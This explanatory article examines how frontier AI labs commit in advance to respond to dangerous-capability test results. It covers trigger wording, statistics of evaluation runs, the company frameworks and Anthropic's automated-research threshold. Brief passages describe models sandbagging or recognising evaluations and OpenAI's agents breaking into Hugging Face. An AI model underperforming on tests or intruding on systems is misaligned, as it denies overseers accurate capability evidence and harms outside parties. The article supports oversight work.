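# Pre-committed responses to dangerous-capability evaluation results at frontier AI labs

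## What a pre-committed response is and why labs write them

A pre-committed response is an action that an AI company says in advance it will take if a test finds that one of its models can do something dangerous. For example, OpenAI has said that if a model can give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, it will put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing the model. This commitment comes from version 2 of OpenAI's policy, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that designs tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Later versions may differ, because OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The previous month, OpenAI's own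 AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without human direction. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes an ideal weapons test. Evaluators would give reasonably able people with no relevant training some money, some time, basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and see whether they succeed more often than a control group that has everything except the model. Nobody can run this test, because a success would be a catastrophe, so evaluators use approximations. Some would be laboratory tasks that reproduce the hardest steps with a harmless organism, but far more often evaluators ask the model questions about biology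 and chemistry that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser. Doing well removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

A model that fails a dangerous-capability test may pass it with a better prompt, further training or access to tools, so how reassuring a failure is depends on how hard evaluators tried to draw out the model's best performance. Evaluators call this work elicitation.

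A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which the lab has committed to respond. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire and gives a detailed example. A malicious actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000, and six months, and the model's advice gives him, say, a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model that capable. To control use, the lab can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what people ask, or limit who gets access. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals the weights can undo the refusal training.

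Labs set all this down in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for their most capable ("frontier") models. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic uses the name Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind uses Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments", another name for pre-committed responses, as a key part of these frameworks. Much of a typical framework also covers how the lab will test, report and revise, so readers may have to search for the commitments themselves.

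### The five parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has five parts: a trigger, a response, a decision-maker, exceptions and a condition for resuming. It can fail at any of these, and a strong part does little to make up for a weak one.

The trigger is the finding that puts the response into force, together with the rule for reaching that finding. OpenAI's trigger is based on comparing what a novice can do with the model's help and what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. This sets a baseline, but two honest evaluators could still disagree about whether the help was "meaningful", and a lab with a product to release can resolve that doubt in its own favour.

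The response is what the lab will do and, just as important, by when. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI distinguished a High threshold, at which adequate safeguards must be in place before release, from a Critical one, at which they must be in place during development. The distinction matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November after the Hugging Face breach, described one safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A framework can also contain thresholds but hardly any response, in which case the lab could keep its word while doing very little. Karnofsky found that Google DeepMind's early framework listed levels of danger and a range of safeguards without matching one to the other, and that the company would decide case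 by case.

A pre-committed response needs a decider, someone who declares that the trigger is met and that the response is good enough. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff for these questions, but the company's leaders can override it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts recommended that OpenAI remove that power. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The experts' complaint about Google DeepMind was more basic, because they could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

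Exceptions let a lab proceed even though the trigger has been met. Karnofsky gives an example in which a lab reserves the right to stop complying if a competitor that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. This is defensible because the world may be no safer if a careful lab stops and a careless one overtakes it. But in a race some competitor is nearly always close, and a lab gives up nothing by using the exception unless duties come with it. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, recalls that the early proposals did attach duties. A lab that used the exception was to tell the authorities that the risk had become intolerable, argue for state intervention, and be open with its employees and the public.

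Drafters seem to neglect the condition for resuming more than any other part. A pause (a temporary stop to training, internal use or release) needs a stated end, or it will last until someone senior grows impatient and ends it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, in each case only if competitors stopped too. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that nobody had defined what would trigger such a pause, what would lift it or who would adjudicate, which are three of the five parts counted here.

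### Where the practice came from

METR developed the idea in early 2023, with advice from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others. Painter, METR's policy director, frames it as a question to the developer: which specific abilities, if they appeared in your models, would you today consider yourself unprepared to handle safely? Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in 2024.

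Karnofsky stated the practice most plainly in his September 2024 primer: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary until they are. He helped develop the idea in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He describes the early commitments as prototypes and says that, in the long run, voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He looks to outside auditors and, eventually, regulation to do that.

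By then a summit had spread the practice beyond the first three companies. In Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments were voluntary, and each company was to set its own thresholds. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quoted Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who welcomed the commitments and added that regulation would have to accompany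 them. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined shortly before the Paris summit, bringing the number of signatories to twenty.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Besides the first three companies, they were Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, xAI, Naver, Magic and G42. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so the Paris deadline probably prompted some of them. Ten months after the deadline, METR's list still showed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

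The gap remained in mid-2026. Using evidence up to 3 June, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Zhipu (by then called Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. However, seventeen Chinese developers had signed separate voluntary commitments in 2024. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) describes these as a similar initiative, with promises to define baselines for risk and to manage risk throughout development.

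Twelve overstates how many labs have pre-committed to anything. METR recorded capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

### Why decide before the result arrives

One argument for deciding early is that people judge under less pressure before a result than after it. Painter says that, to a lab's leaders, the group that makes models more capable is the "lifeblood" of the company, while the safety and security teams are nice to have. After a bad result, that group has to stop, perhaps with a release already planned. Months earlier, the same leaders can consider the question without a product at stake. They can also agree on a response without agreeing about how near the danger is, a point Karnofsky and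 Painter both emphasize. Someone who thinks a weapons-capable model is decades away loses little by accepting a rule for what to do when one appears.

Easy agreement in advance is poor evidence that a lab will act. The sceptic signed because he expected the rule to require little more than paying for some tests. If the tests do find a dangerous capability, he will be among those who must live with consequences he never seriously considered, and he may well look for a way out.

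The argument from preparation is stronger. Some safeguards, such as good security for model weights, take a long time to build. Painter reports a conversation about a frontier company with fewer than thirty employees that might have had to take its whole team off research to meet the security requirements. A lab that learns it needs such safeguards only on the day of the result will have to either halt for a long time or break its promise. If it has already written down which safeguards it will need at which threshold, it can start hiring earlier. Anthropic has stated, in a passage Karnofsky quotes, that its security and testing teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Painter says he has seen policies of this kind draw people and money into safety work that he doubts would have gone there otherwise. He advises the companies on writing these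 policies, but his testimony is consistent with Anthropic's account of itself.

A published promise also lets outsiders hold the lab to its word. The Seoul signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve published frameworks, found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 percent on the study's scale, three times the median.

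Labs also revise these policies. Anthropic's has gone from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and in version 3.0, in February 2026, the company withdrew its pledge to pause. A lab can revise its policy in good faith. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained why in public, and in such a young field, a policy that nobody could correct would soon be useless. But an outsider who wants to hold a lab to its commitments has to know which version was in force when the evaluation result came in.

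Anyone who drafts a commitment like this, or has to decide how far to rely on one, needs to know whether each part is well made, whether the lab's leaders will act on it when the result is bad and a release is waiting, and whether anyone can test that while there is still time to fix problems. A careful reading of the framework can answer only the first question. The other two depend on what leaders have done with unwelcome results, and on how far the lab's members are jointly willing and able to carry out its promises, a condition that organisational researchers call readiness for change.

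## Wording the trigger: when does a test result count as dangerous?

A lab sets a trigger in four steps. It describes how a model could help cause a disaster, states how capable the model would have to be, picks tests relevant to that capability, and decides what the results mean. A well-worded threshold is of little use without the last step, because the lab would have no rule for getting from a score to a decision.

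### From a scenario to a finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first limits which capabilities the company tracks. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must not have been possible with the tools of 2021. Tests must also be able to measure the capability. OpenAI thinks that a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction could contribute to severe harm, but it has no threshold for this ability, partly because such abilities are hard to measure.

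For cyberattacks, the worst scenario is that a single actor uses a model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. OpenAI derives two thresholds from this scenario. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

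OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 that had been disclosed more recently. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways into both. OpenAI did not rely on a single score to reach its conclusion. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI describes successful attacks on two, so the company seems to have interpreted the threshold cautiously.

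Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's evaluators can observe whether a model breaks into a hardened system. Google DeepMind's evaluators must also estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much more damage they would do, which they cannot learn from testing the model alone.

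Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. A startling result on a hacking test therefore triggers no commitments under the policy unless it also bears on one of these four. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd, though he grants the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

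### Three rules for deciding

Even with a threshold and test results, a lab needs a rule for deciding whether the results meet the threshold. The choice of rule can matter more than the threshold's wording.

A fixed-score rule sets a threshold in advance, such as the model completing a simulated attack in at least half of its runs. Anyone who has the results can apply this rule, and a lab cannot reinterpret it after seeing them. But the score is only a proxy for danger. If the test is too easy, harmless models will meet the threshold, and if the model has seen the answers in training, its score means little. A fixed threshold also goes out of date when models reach the top of the scale, as Astra did on ExploitBench.

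Under an "unable to rule out" rule, the trigger is met, and the lab must respond, unless the evidence excludes the dangerous capability. One of Anthropic's current thresholds works roughly this way. It applies once it is "plausible" that AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The drawback of such a rule is false alarms. As models improve, dangerous capabilities get harder to rule out, and a lab that has to respond to every new model will be tempted to rewrite the rule.

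The most flexible option is a written argument that the model is below the threshold. The lab collects test scores, expert opinion, experience with earlier models and other relevant evidence, and somebody decides whether the argument is good enough. This approach can include evidence that no single score captures, but it makes the trigger depend on who decides, and a reader who doubts the conclusion has no simple way to check it.

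### How many clean runs are enough?

A model that fails a simulated attack in all ten test runs could still have a true success rate of one in four. If the true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent.

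To rule out a success rate of 5 percent or higher with 95 percent confidence, an evaluator needs 59 runs without a success, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the plan allows one success, it needs 93 runs. The evaluator has to set the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the results look good will understate the risk.

Even 5 percent may be too high, because an attacker can often try again. The table's last column gives the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds, assuming the highest true rate consistent with the clean runs.

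| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate not excluded (95%) | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

A test with some successes can still leave the model's true success rate uncertain. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a computer network, and the model completed three. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 7 to 65 percent.

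Suppose a lab had set its trigger at a success rate of 50 percent. The model's 30 percent falls below the trigger under a fixed-score rule but meets it under an "unable to rule out" rule, because 50 percent lies well inside the interval. Nine successes in thirty runs, the same rate, would have excluded 50 percent, and both rules would have given the same result. A written argument could support either conclusion. The lab might say that a simulation is easier than a defended network, and a critic might answer that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

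If the trigger says only that the model "can" complete the attack, a single success meets it, regardless of the interval around the measured success rate, while no number of failures proves that the model can't. A drafter should therefore specify whether the trigger means the bare ability or a success rate. If it means a rate, the drafter should also state how many runs the evaluators must do and which end of the interval counts.

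### Tests that reassure falsely

These figures are valid only if the runs show what the model can do. If the elicitation was poor, 59 failures mostly reflect the evaluators' set-up, and more runs don't help because each one repeats the same mistake.

Anthropic's first policy tried to address weak elicitation by specifying how much effort to put into it, for instance 1 percent of compute. Since 2024 the company has instead asked evaluators to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. This standard is closer to what matters but much harder to verify, because nobody can know in advance how hard an adversary will try.

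Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI calls it sandbagging when a model's responses to an evaluation differ significantly from its performance under real conditions, making the result invalid. In such cases, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

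In tests for dangerous capabilities, weak elicitation and test recognition by the model usually lower scores. They do the most harm under a fixed-score rule, where a low score is enough to conclude that the trigger hasn't been met. Under an "unable to rule out" rule, doubts about elicitation count towards the trigger. A lab that prefers fixed scores can get some of the same protection by specifying a minimum elicitation effort in writing and stating that it won't accept a low score if the model shows signs of recognizing the test.

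### What Anthropic gave up when it dropped fixed tests

Anthropic has used more than one of these rules and explains many of the changes in its policy's changelog. The 2023 version relied on tests specified in advance, which the board was to approve. It required a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a test while still some way short of the threshold. Anthropic was to test every three months, and without a buffer, a lab that tests only at intervals may discover a dangerous capability after it has trained the model.

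In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the pre-specified tests with an affirmative case, a written argument that its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds. It said fixed tests might miss new risks or give a positive result well before a model was dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations rather than better ones, so Anthropic moved to six months, or sooner if a model's effective compute (a measure combining computing power with better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It also said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

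These are good reasons, but the change made the rule harder for outsiders to check. An outsider who had the scores could in principle have seen whether a model had crossed the 2023 threshold, but under the 2024 rule they had to judge an argument based on tests the lab chose. The commitment attached to the finding was still firm, as Anthropic said it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

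Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the earlier policy as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses. The policy now calls for a "strong argument" about the level of risk, and Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports that weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. The company admits that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that people may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that everything rests on trust, because the standard is a strong argument and Anthropic can change the text at any time.

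METR tried to check such an argument when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. It concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations and the survey itself.

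An expert reviewer can evidently find the weaknesses in a written argument. But METR had seen some of the non-public evidence through other work with Anthropic, and its review is dated May, about three months after the policy took effect. An ordinary reader would have had neither the evidence nor the time. A commitment that rests on written arguments therefore needs a reviewer who has access to the evidence and a deadline for the review that falls before the decision.

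Fixed tests would have worked poorly here too. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August, with models scoring so near the top that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. A rule based on a fixed score on those tests would have been triggered, perhaps long before there was any danger. Anthropic was right that such tests stop being useful, but it could still have named a replacement that outsiders could check.

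### The hard case: automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. No benchmark measures this directly. Anthropic added an AI research threshold in 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and revised it again in April and July 2026. In the July changelog, the company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

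The current wording gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

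Doubling here means two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold scale-up. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold scale-up (nine times nine). This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

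The baseline is also demanding. Progress has to be double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is even stricter. One of its indicators for Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

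Anthropic described its April revision as mostly clarification, but said that the changes to this threshold were partly substantive. The July revision addressed a harder case, in which growth in computing power slows and AI tools make up the difference, so that overall progress stays constant but would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the forces slowing progress might continue to offset the help from AI. One advantage of this choice is that the overall rate of progress is easier to measure than what the rate would have been without AI tools. However, it also means that a lab could come to depend on AI for most of its progress without ever meeting this part of the trigger.

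### Just under two

The August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, was the first real test of the new wording. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its work by less than a factor of two, but it was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

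A score of 1.97 passes under a fixed-score rule with the line at two, but plainly fails under an "unable to rule out" rule. Anthropic used a written argument and concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not. METR's stronger complaint was that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

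On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on about eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR measured improvement by the growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

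That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. For its overall estimate, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

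The measured acceleration also depended on which models were included. Anthropic put the figure at 1.7 in its document on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An outsider working only from public models would have measured less acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported being around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster employees do not make a whole company faster to the same degree.

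None of this translates directly into the policy's terms. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Its comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, also differs from the policy's baseline, which is the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case twice that rate is less than twice the fastest rate. But if AI was already helping during the comparison period, the rate without AI was lower and the true acceleration is larger than it looks.

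Reasonable people can thus read the same report and disagree about whether Anthropic crossed the line. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and the policy, and thought it looked as though Anthropic already had. Her comment appears in thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Crossing a threshold by expectation

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted by Zinner, that it had met the threshold. It based this determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy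 lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed acceleration.

Including expectations was sensible, because a trigger based only on observed results may go off too late to govern the work it was written for. Benchmark scores measure research that is already finished, and in the same prospectus Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

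This threshold, too, is hard for the public to check. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. His reason for secrecy is serious, and it would apply to almost any evidence about this threshold. If the best evidence will always be secret, drafters have to assume the public will never be able to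 confirm the finding.

Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A lab should specify in the trigger where and how soon it will report that the trigger has been met, because outsiders can't ask about a response they don't know is due.

The policy notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. For AI research, an earlier threshold might be a 1.5-fold acceleration on a published index that counts unreleased models, with the figure confirmed by an outside evaluator. This would be a cruder measure of danger than the present wording, but it would require a lab to start preparing while people still disagreed about whether the acceleration was 1.97-fold or 2-fold.

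## Choosing the response: what the lab promises to do

A dangerous model can cause harm in roughly three ways. A customer can misuse it, a thief can copy the weights and run it without restrictions, or the model can do damage on its own while it runs inside the lab. A lab's possible responses range from more tests to a halt in training, and each one deals with only some of these dangers. Responses are usually ranked from lightest to heaviest by how much they burden the lab. This ranking is a poor guide to how much protection they give, because a heavy response doesn't include the lighter ones. For example, a lab that halts training can still have its weights stolen if it guards them badly.

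### From more testing to a halt in training

More testing is the least burdensome response and probably the easiest to abuse. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lets its Safety Advisory Group ask for a "deep dive" when automated tests leave the group unsure. This can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. These lower the risk of a wrong decision, but the model is just as dangerous while the tests go on. A promise to test further therefore needs an end date and interim precautions. In August 2026, OpenAI could not yet rule out that its Astra model was Critical, and it tightened security without waiting for a final determination, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

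Stronger security for the weights makes theft less likely. For its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer reach roughly SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, at which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and cause a catastrophe. However, this security doesn't stop customers who misuse the model through the ordinary product, or employees who already have access. For automated research, Anthropic therefore also recommends that the lab restrict and monitor what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with its models.

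A lab can also release the model but limit who may use it and for what. Besides refusal training, it can screen requests with classifiers (smaller models that detect dangerous content) and reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users. These measures stop most casual misuse, but an attacker may still find a way past the screening, and a vetted user may turn out to be malicious or lose control of an account. Anthropic says it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

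Delaying the release eliminates the risk posed by customers for as long as the delay lasts. It doesn't reduce the risk of theft, because the weights are already on the lab's servers, or the risk of the model acting harmfully inside the lab. That internal risk can grow if employees use the model heavily during the delay. A delay also achieves little unless someone uses the time to build the missing safeguards.

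Limits on internal use address that gap. For Astra, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, isolated its test environments, and paused any Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements. Such limits reduce what a misbehaving model or a malicious employee can do. But the model still runs, so the protection depends on how well the model is isolated. If training continues, the lab may also produce a more capable model than the limits were designed for.

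A halt in training stops the model from becoming more capable and ends any risk from its actions during training. The existing weights can still be stolen, and employees may still be using earlier versions. The amount of work a halt covers can also vary widely. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold but continued smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A commitment to halt should state which runs stop and whether testing and internal use also stop.

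OpenAI wants its advisory group to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Targeted measures make sense because each danger needs its own remedy. But a preference for little disruption also favours the cheapest responses, which a lab under commercial pressure already has reason to choose.

### OpenAI's rule for High and Critical models

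OpenAI links the timing of its response to the kind of danger. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk, such as terrorism with known biological agents, while a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for High models before deployment and for Critical models as early as development.

The full rule for High models is more complicated, because the requirements vary by field:

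- In biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release.
- In cybersecurity it requires the same two things, and also safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) for large-scale internal use.
- In AI self-improvement it requires only security controls.

So the "deployment" in "before deployment" sometimes includes release to the lab's own staff, which a reader or manager might miss if they assume it always means release to customers.

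The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. Elsewhere, the framework rules this out by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Still, a drafter would do better to put both conditions in one sentence, so that nobody can quote the easier one alone.

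Version 2 left the Critical standard to be written later. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, when Astra was possibly at that level. According to Constantin, the company said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI has since concluded that Astra is Critical, but apparently had not published the rewritten framework by the start of December.

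OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document is not the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, and it can define catastrophic risk differently from that older policy. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company's promises are therefore spread across both frameworks and a series of later posts. The posts contain some of the most concrete promises but probably have weaker legal standing, because California's law requires developers to comply with the framework they publish.

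### What seven companies promise

The table compares promises by stage. Anthropic's row comes from version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026), and OpenAI's from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The other rows rely on METR's December 2025 comparison, and those companies may have changed their policies since. METR compared conditions for halting development and deployment but had no separate category for internal use, so a company marked "not compared" may still make promises about it.

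| Company | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No unconditional pledge to pause; at the automated-research threshold, ambitious security projects and logs of all critical development work | Public reports on the models' capabilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | Keep or improve current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons |
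| OpenAI | High: security controls. Critical: adequate safeguards, and a halt until the company has specified the standard | High in cyber: safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use | High: safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Conditions for halting | Not compared | Conditions for halting |
| Meta | Stop if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk | Not compared | Conditions for halting |
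| Microsoft | Conditions for halting | Not compared | Conditions for halting |
| Amazon | No conditions for halting | Not compared | Conditions for halting |
| xAI | No conditions for halting | Not compared | Conditions for halting |

All seven also promise to protect model weights. They differ most clearly on training, where METR found no conditions for halting development at Amazon or xAI. A company that promises only to hold back a release can keep training a model that has already met the threshold.

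"Conditions for halting" covers both strong and weak promises. Meta says it will stop development, but only if it cannot mitigate the risk, and a team that believes it is one fix away from success may never conclude that it can't. Amazon's developers are to apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it is unclear which of them it has committed to following.

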